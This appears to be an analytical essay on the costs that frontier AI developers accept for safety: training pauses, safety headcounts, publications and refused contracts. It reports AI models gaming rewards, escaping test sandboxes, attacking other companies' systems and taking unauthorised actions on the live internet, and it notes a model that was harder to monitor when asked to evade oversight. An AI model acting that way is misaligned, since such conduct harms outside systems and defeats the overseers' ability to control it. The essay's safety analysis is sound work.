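The estimate may be too low, because OpenAI paused its largest training run for more than two weeks. If it stopped that run on 21 July, when it disclosed the break-in, the pause lasted 38 days, which is equivalent to about a point and a half. Other Astra work was also on hold for part of August. According to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), OpenAI said Astra could already do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Restrictions on its use may therefore have slowed other projects. In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures.

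There are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. The 14 points a year come from every kind of improvement, including better pretraining and new research ideas, and OpenAI stopped only part of this work. Fixing flawed training early can also save time later. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. If Anthropic had noticed a month later, it might have had to discard a month of training.

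The financial cost is just as uncertain. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.9 billion every two weeks. If the paused RL would have used a tenth of that two-week spending and the chips had sat idle, OpenAI would have wasted about $190 million. It probably wasted less, because it could use the chips for other work. Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure includes any income OpenAI may lose if its later models are delayed.

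### Why OpenAI paused

No law required OpenAI to stop, but it was under political pressure. Its admission in July prompted calls for curbs on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development. The letter came a week before OpenAI announced its slowdown, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), citing the Guardian.

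The letter can't explain the two-week pause, though. OpenAI did not publish the starting date, but the two weeks were over by 18 August, so the pause must have begun by 4 August, about a week before Sanders wrote and three days before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra. The earlier calls for regulation may still have influenced the decision, because a company that wants to avoid stricter laws has a commercial reason to show that it can restrain itself.

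The restrictions on Astra are a clearer case of OpenAI keeping a promise. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, committed it to hold back development of a model with critical capabilities until it had adequate safeguards. For two and a half years this commitment required little of the company, because none of its models came close to the critical level in cybersecurity. When one did, OpenAI paused work that it could have continued. Because OpenAI had failed to deliver the compute it promised the Superalignment team, the pause is useful evidence that it keeps some of its safety promises even when doing so holds back its work. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and it said in August that it would revise the framework.

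Much of the pause would have made sense even to a company that cared only about its own interests. After the break-in, OpenAI knew that its models could escape from its test environments, and it could not safely run similar tests until it had repaired those environments. Continuing to train models that cheat and attack other companies would have exposed it to lawsuits and might have wasted the compute. The security researcher Joshua Saxe called the pause the behaviour of "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". Mowshowitz thinks self-interest explains much of the pause, but still gives OpenAI some credit. He reasons that nobody can expect a company to take expensive precautions if it won't take cheap or profitable ones.

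OpenAI needed some of the two-week pause for repairs. Only the remaining days count as time given up for safety, and there may have been few of them. The wait for the largest run is harder to attribute entirely to repairs, because OpenAI held that run while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. A less careful company might have restarted it as soon as the sandboxes were secure.

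OpenAI was also losing senior staff. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had recently left, as had its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported the view of Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Some of these losses may have had little to do with safety, since OpenAI's chief operating officer and chief revenue officer also left that summer. Still, keeping a few experienced researchers can be worth more to a frontier developer than two weeks of RL.

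The planned share listing gave OpenAI reasons both to pause and to keep going. It had filed confidentially for a US listing in June, after raising money in March at a valuation of $852 billion. If another break-in had lowered that valuation by 0.1 percent, shareholders would have lost about $850 million, several times the estimated cost of leaving the chips idle. But investors also value growth. Anthropic already had higher annualised revenue, at more than $65 billion against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, and a long pause could have made OpenAI appear to be falling further behind. A short pause with a public explanation fits both concerns quite well.

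Altman gave a different reason. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he denied that a single incident had prompted the caution, and pointed to the speed of progress and models becoming superhuman in many ways. He told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its infrastructure. These statements are compatible if the incident exposed a problem that researchers were already seeing elsewhere. In that case, concern for safety could have played a large part in the decision, but the private gain (P) was big enough to justify a two-week pause even without that concern.

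### Whether OpenAI gave itself enough time

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for how developers should respond to safety problems. She argued that developers should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they are required to, and that this matters more than pausing for a fixed period. By her standard, a two-week pause may be long enough for some problems but far too short for others.

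Outsiders have only limited evidence about whether OpenAI met it. On 18 August Mia Glaese, who oversees safety and alignment there, said the company was far from having everything back to normal. It restarted its largest RL run ten days later. OpenAI built a simulated version of the hacking test with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that OpenAI had made progress on the behaviour behind the July break-in, although Astra was harder to monitor when testers asked it to evade oversight.

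Freedman considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, but said its length and quality would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. This difficulty makes it easier to end a pause too early, because staff who want to restart training can say they have found no remaining problem, and their colleagues have no clear result to wait for. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

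### Anthropic's position in the same week

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause. Citing recent security incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was not slowing development broadly, and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in the report.

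Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were already using both models heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. This made it harder to be sure the safeguards were sufficient.

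One reading is that Anthropic refused to accept the losses a pause would bring. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic argued in the new version that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic also stood to gain from continuing while OpenAI stopped. One AI analyst predicted that Anthropic would probably become the first company to build artificial general intelligence as a result, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

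The other reading is that Anthropic had already spent time and staff on safeguards that made a broad pause unnecessary. It described this work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze all changes for about a month to the RL environments it used in production (the simulated tasks in which its models train). It had been adding new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of its environments for faults such as rewarding cheating or containing broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most of the teams involved had met their targets and could return to their usual work.

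Anthropic tested what might have happened without this work by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, this model tried to escape its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the claim that repairing environments reduces dangerous behaviour, although a company that wants reliable products would have good reason to repair them anyway.

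On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run by outside organisations. It had relied on the testers to configure the environments correctly, and one of those environments had internet access by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic later acknowledged that in its earlier security work it had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones.

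On 31 August Anthropic also revealed that it had paused training unreleased models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and had temporarily halted some security tests. The RL pause was probably in force on 14 August, when Anthropic was publicly arguing that it did not need to pause its most capable models. Anthropic told Axios that it had used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By the end of the month it had resumed most RL, but some high-risk environments remained on hold.

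Anthropic therefore refused only a broader pause. If it had believed that stopping more work would make its models much safer, its refusal would put an upper limit on how much it would give up for safety. But it said it believed the opposite, and outsiders can't tell whether it reached that conclusion from the evidence or because pausing would have been expensive. The partial pause does put a lower limit on how much it would give up, but Anthropic had much the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to prevent another incident, and was preparing for its own share listing.

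*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judged Anthropic's RL pause similar to OpenAI's but apparently smaller. The comparison depends on how much of Anthropic's RL used the higher-risk environments, which the company did not disclose. Pausing them for four weeks would have stopped the same proportion of a month's training as a complete two-week halt if they accounted for half of its RL, but a fifth as much if they accounted for a tenth.

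## The share of staff who work on safety

Safety work also takes the time of people who could be building or selling products. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which she called a rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) work full time on safety, or 3.4 percent.

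According to Mentat, Olson did not disclose how she counted safety staff or defined a safety job. Mentat gives no figure for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which may not be the numbers Olson used. If they are, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

OpenAI employed about 4,500 people at the time, according to an anonymous blog post, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). OpenAI's 200 safety staff would then be 4.4 percent of its workforce, while safety staff would be at most 2.7 percent of the other three companies' combined workforce. That is surprisingly low for a group that includes Anthropic. It may be because Google DeepMind employs many scientists and product staff, or because the figures for different companies cover different jobs.

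### Which jobs count

Mentat points out that alignment research, policy work, trust and safety, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are different jobs. A count of safety staff could include any of them. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees. Forty study how to control future, more capable models, 60 try to prevent criminals from misusing the current ones, 100 write and enforce rules on content such as hate speech, and 120 protect the company's computers and models from intruders. The safety share could be anything from 1 to 8 percent, depending on which of these groups are counted.

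| Work counted as safety | People | Share of all 4,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | 40 | 1% |
| The same, plus preventing misuse | 100 | 2.5% |
| The same, plus content policy | 200 | 5% |
| The same, plus security | 320 | 8% |

The 40 researchers are also 4 percent of the company's research staff, so a critic could put the share at 1 percent and the company could put it at 4 percent, and both figures would be correct.

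The broader definitions mostly add work that a company would pay for anyway. Every large software company employs security engineers, and most business customers don't want a product that produces hate speech. Research on controlling models that don't exist yet has much less commercial benefit. The 40 researchers are therefore better evidence of V, the value that the developer puts on safety itself, than the other 280 employees are.

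A narrow count of the real companies is far below Olson's. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that 40 people worked full time on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The first three add up to 85, or 0.8 percent of 11,000 employees. The figures differ most for OpenAI, with 15 people in September 2025 and reportedly about 200 by March 2026. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from which jobs each figure covers.

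The 2025 estimate used an AI research tool to find organisations, and their websites and published research to estimate their staff numbers. It counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. Some readers thought the results were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The author agreed that the method misses people who divide their time between safety and other work.

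### Salespeople and job openings

When a company hires more salespeople, the share of its employees who work on safety falls, even if its research doesn't change. For Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the companies' open positions in early March. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17 to 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 percent of OpenAI's. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

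Denain and Hutcheson did not report safety jobs separately. If they counted safety research as research, it made up at most 7 percent of OpenAI's openings, and probably much less. They also found 21 openings at OpenAI for designing its own chips, or 3 percent of the total. That implies roughly 700 openings, of which about 50 were in research of any kind and about 200 in sales.

Job openings are a poor guide to existing staff, though. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A company that finds safety researchers through personal contacts may not advertise for them at all.

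According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI planned to expand to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with most of the new jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. If the number of safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 percent. OpenAI would have to hire about 155 more safety staff to keep the share constant. A falling share would therefore mean only that OpenAI had chosen to expand other work faster, not that it had cut its safety work.

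### Counting publications

Another way to estimate the effort a company puts into safety is to look at what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. It used a Gemini language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then classed each publication as safety or not, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

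Anthropic's share clearly fell, while OpenAI's rose. Google DeepMind's was lower than either but seemed to be rising slightly. The author concluded that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally, and that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from around 2023. But the samples were small, and the companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

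The study also missed a lot of Anthropic's safety research, much of which is published on a separate alignment blog that the author had not included. A reader listed more than a dozen missing posts, and the author agreed to add the blog in a later version. The decline at Anthropic may partly reflect this omission. The author suggested that it may also reflect an increase in posts about products such as Anthropic's coding tool.

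A more general problem is that companies publish safety research more readily than research that would help their rivals. Suppose a developer completes 100 research projects, 10 of them about safety. If it publishes all 10 and 10 of the other 90, half of its publications are about safety, although only a tenth of its research was. If it becomes more secretive and publishes only 5 of the other 90, the safety share of its publications rises to two thirds without any additional safety work. OpenAI's share could have risen for a similar reason.

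Companies can also hold back safety research. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told the study's author that they found it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a "chilling effect" there on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

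### Departures and closed teams

Kokotajlo also gave one of the few estimates of how one company's safety staff changed over time. He said in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). By his count, almost half had left within a few months.

Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and no longer worked there, so his numbers are approximate. But Goldman names ten of the people who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and another OpenAI cofounder, John Schulman, so a total of about 14 is plausible. The figures don't include any replacements, and some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

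Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety researchers had left one by one, with "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, so the fall of 14 was not a staffing decision by OpenAI. Higher salaries might not have kept them. Leike's complaints were about compute and priorities, so keeping researchers like him might have required the chips that OpenAI had refused his team. If so, part of the fall in safety staff resulted from those earlier refusals and is not separate evidence of how much OpenAI was willing to spend on safety.

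OpenAI closed more teams after Superalignment. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI moved his AGI Readiness team into other groups. Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, whose job was to ensure that the company's work benefited humanity. The team had seven members and had existed for 16 months. OpenAI reassigned the members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

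The closure may have had almost no effect on OpenAI's safety headcount, since seven people are less than 0.2 percent of 4,500 and a reassigned employee may still work on safety. It may have affected the company's decisions more, because a small team with a mandate to question what the company is doing can have more influence than the same people working separately.

Several other people left AI companies at about the same time. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and was the first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma wrote of repeatedly seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over the company's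 plans for advertising in ChatGPT. The newsletter Memorandum also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed a vice-president of product policy after disagreements over a proposed "adult mode", though this doesn't establish that the disagreements were the reason.

The departures continued, and by August OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems and three other senior people in safety and ethics. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity.

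A list of departures can't show whether the safety teams shrank, because it leaves out everyone who joined. If a company has 200 safety staff and a tenth of them leave each year, it loses 20 people a year through ordinary turnover. The seniority of those who left is more informative. When Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI, Superalignment lost its main advocate as well as one of its members. If a company replaces a senior safety researcher with a junior one, its headcount stays the same, but it may become less likely to accept an expensive safety measure.

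### The three dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI responded publicly the next day.

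OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publicly say what information they had shared or which policies they had broken.

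Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, one of the organisations OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

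The two accounts may be partly compatible. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR and still objected to something he disclosed. An outside investigation is useful only if the investigators learn things the company might prefer to keep private, so strict confidentiality rules can conflict with the investigation even when everyone acts in good faith. Without seeing the messages and policies, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or removed people who had been too open with its investigators.

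If OpenAI's account is right, the case is little evidence of what the company would give up for safety, because any company would act against staff who leaked its secrets. If the researchers are right, OpenAI refused to give up control over what outside investigators learned. Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three were involved in the Hugging Face investigation, so on the researchers' account the refusal would have concerned the company's most serious known safety failure.

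The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Three people are about 1.5 percent of a safety staff of 200, so losing them would barely have changed the headcount. But if 50 of the others became less willing to report problems or talk to outside testers, OpenAI would have lost much more safety work than the three could have done themselves.

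### What a staff share can show about willingness to pay

Salaries are a small part of what a frontier developer spends. If OpenAI's 200 safety staff cost an average of $1 million a year each, the total is $200 million, or 0.4 percent of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026. At the rate in the earlier estimate, monitoring 30 percent of its inference would cost almost three times as much as the staff. Doubling its safety staff could therefore add much less to a company's costs than expanding its monitoring.

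The size of the Superalignment team is an incomplete measure of OpenAI's commitment, because OpenAI provided the people but not most of the compute it had pledged. The pledge implied about a thousand H100s for each member. At a rental price of $2 an hour, these would have cost about $17.5 million per member a year, many times what OpenAI is likely to have paid a researcher.

Pay can also understate the cost of assigning someone to safety. If a researcher earns $1 million a year but could have improved a product enough to bring in $10 million, the company gives up the $10 million. Outsiders can't easily estimate this loss, but some decisions provide evidence of it. Anthropic, for example, paused most new product features in the spring of 2026 when it moved about 150 engineers to security and related work. That was almost four times the 2025 estimate of its full-time safety researchers. The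 move is better evidence than ordinary headcount of what Anthropic would give up, although it was temporary and partly served customers.

The supply of qualified people also limits this share. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety worldwide, and that their number was growing by 21 percent a year. If OpenAI had wanted a tenth of its 4,500 employees to be experienced safety researchers, it would have needed 450, or three quarters of the field. Scarcity therefore partly explains a low share. It becomes a weaker excuse over time, because a company can train its own engineers and researchers for safety work, and OpenAI reassigned many researchers to alignment and monitoring within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in.

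Hiring does have one advantage as evidence, because a company can add safety staff one at a time, whereas it must accept or refuse many other measures as a whole. If it could hire another good safety researcher and decides not to, it has judged the combined value of that person's work, V + P, to be less than the cost. But this sets an upper bound only on the value of the next hire. A team may already have more people than its compute can support, in which case another researcher would add little, and the same company might still pay for a measure it expected to work better.

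Headcounts will also become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Suppose one developer has 100 safety researchers and runs 100 AI agents on safety problems, while another has 20 researchers and runs 5,000 agents. The second may do far more safety research with a fifth of the staff, if its researchers can check what the agents produce.

The same change can hide a decline in the share of research that goes to safety. If a developer keeps 5 percent of its researchers on safety but gives them only 1 percent of its research agents, that share falls as the agents take over more of the work. An outsider would need to know how the company divides its research compute to detect this, and OpenAI never published that figure for its 20 percent pledge.

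## Contracts and revenue given up

A developer also gives up revenue when it turns a customer away, and it may lose other business if the customer retaliates, though its models remain as capable and its researchers lose no time. Anthropic risked these losses in February 2026, when it refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for every lawful purpose.

### The terms Anthropic refused

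Anthropic and the Defense Department signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises an appeals court's account of what followed. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February.

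Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. He wrote that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, although such weapons might one day be needed for national defence. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met his concern.

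President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to the June 2026 essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the government had never before publicly applied that label to an American company. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Rivals took the business. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and within hours of Trump's order OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said that its contract and technical safeguards ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance. If OpenAI is right about its safeguards, it kept much of the protection without losing the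 customer, so its decision does not clearly show the most it would give up for safety.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March. In August she ruled that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

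The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court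 reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most about $100 million a year for two years, and in February the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the direct loss was about 0.7 percent of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so by then the whole contract was worth little more than one day's revenue.

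The designation threatened much more revenue. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic told a federal court the dispute had put billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk. Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, since it was seeking the court's protection. But other customers had reason to be cautious, because any who also worked for the Pentagon had to keep Claude out of that work.

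Anthropic knew about this danger when it refused, as Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that the department had threatened to apply the label. By refusing, it therefore risked losing far more than the contract. Suppose Anthropic was certain to lose $200 million and thought there was a one in four chance of losing another $3 billion. Its expected loss was then $950 million, almost 7 percent of its annual revenue at the time. The chance of winning in court would have lowered this figure, because a victory could bring some of the customers back.

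A loss of $3 billion looks smaller in hindsight because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast afterwards. It would have been more than a fifth of the company's annual revenue in February, but about a tenth of its revenue for the second and third quarters combined. The cost of waiting to release the first Claude chatbot in 2022, by contrast, looked larger in hindsight.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a count of the customers it lost. Its growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this to complaints about some of its models, worries about how long it kept users' data, and a strong new model from OpenAI, none of which involves the Pentagon. But fast growth doesn't prove that the dispute cost Anthropic nothing, since the company might have grown faster without it.

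### What Anthropic gained

The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable attention. Within days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US list of free apps. Individual downloads are only a rough sign of commercial gain, because businesses provide most of the company's revenue. But some businesses also want a supplier they can trust to keep its terms.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and late May, and argues that investors and customers reward the safety they can see. A refusal that involves a lawsuit and a famous opponent is much easier to see than a decision not to train a model. The essay contrasts the publicity over the Pentagon dispute with the ratings from SaferAI, which grades how well AI companies manage risk. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, with no visible effect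 on what investors would pay.

The rise in revenue probably explains much more of the new valuation than the dispute does. Even so, the contrast is a good reason not to generalise from this case. If P, the private gain, is large for public refusals and close to zero for quiet restraint, a company might consistently accept the cost of public refusals and avoid the cost of quiet restraint. But Anthropic could not count on the gain in February, when it faced a hostile government, a three-day deadline and competitors ready to take its place. A company that put no value on safety could have gambled on a better reputation, but signing would have been much safer.

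Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. If he is right, its leaders could sincerely accept a loss to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons and still be reluctant to slow the company's growth, because they would see that growth as good for safety.

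### Whether a limit on use is a safety cost

The lost contract is arguably a safety cost like any other, because Anthropic gave up money to reduce the chance that its models would do serious harm. The comparison of V + P with c is the same whether c is money spent on chips or revenue lost from a customer.

The ban on autonomous weapons also partly resembles alignment work, because Amodei's objection was that a model might do something its operators did not intend, such as attack the wrong target. A developer can respond to that risk by making the model more reliable or by declining to sell it for a job it can't yet do safely.

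The ban on mass surveillance is a less clear example of paying for safety. A perfectly aligned model could carry out surveillance exactly as the customer wished, and the danger would come from the customer. The ban doesn't make the model safer when anyone else uses it, and the surveillance may happen anyway if a rival provides the same service.

Anthropic lost one large customer and risked losing others, but it kept training new models at full speed and selling the same product to everyone else. By contrast, a safer design that needed 20 percent more compute would raise the cost of every model for every customer, and could shorten the company's lead.

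Some limits on use benefit the developer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a hidden safeguard that weakened the model's answers if someone appeared to be using it to develop a rival frontier system. Within hours, researchers found the safeguard described in the model's 319-page safety documentation. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. Anthropic has long argued that the world is safer if careful developers stay ahead, so it may well have had safety in mind. But the restriction also hampered its competitors, so it does not count as a sacrifice.

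The Pentagon dispute is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic would give up to prevent particular uses of its models than of how much it would spend to make all of them safer. It is still some evidence about safety spending, because the same leaders decide both, and in February they accepted a commercial risk without being able to know how large it was.

### Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has also stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei wrote in February that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. By his figure, this direct loss was larger than the one from the Pentagon contract, but it received much less attention.

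In October, Amodei included both decisions in a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, written in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which also includes support for state AI laws and export controls, strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a gift of stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did.

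Refusing Chinese-owned customers has obvious benefits for Anthropic. It makes it harder for Chinese developers to train their own models on Claude's answers, and it supports Anthropic's claim to be on America's side, which became useful once the government had called the company a security risk. The gift of stock may do a lot of good, but it doesn't make a model safer, so it is better evidence of generosity than of willingness to accept an alignment tax.

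### OpenAI's shelved adult mode

OpenAI gave up a possible source of revenue in March 2026, when it indefinitely shelved its plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. Sam Altman had announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with the chatbot from December, but OpenAI then postponed the feature more than once.

Staff and advisers had warned that children would get past the age checks and that some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These safety concerns are serious, but they may not have been OpenAI's only reason. The company was also dropping side projects, including its video app Sora, to concentrate on coding tools and business customers.

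After OpenAI's change of strategy, dropping adult mode may have cost it nothing. If the same engineers and chips could earn more on business products, the decision left the company better off, even before counting the lawsuits it might have faced if the age checks had failed.

The order of events also suggests that the safety objections were not enough by themselves to end the project. OpenAI had heard them months earlier and had kept the project going after dismissing a vice-president who reportedly opposed it. The objections may have contributed to the postponements, since OpenAI needed better age checks before it could launch. But it abandoned the feature only when it had a commercial reason, so we can infer very little from the decision about V, the value OpenAI put on safety itself.

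### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and within about a month was a public company worth around $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Investors had reason to care how much profit it might give up for its mission.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much profit they should give up.

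According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force the company to accept a contract it had refused. They are more likely to influence it through the share price, which affects staff pay and the cost of raising money.

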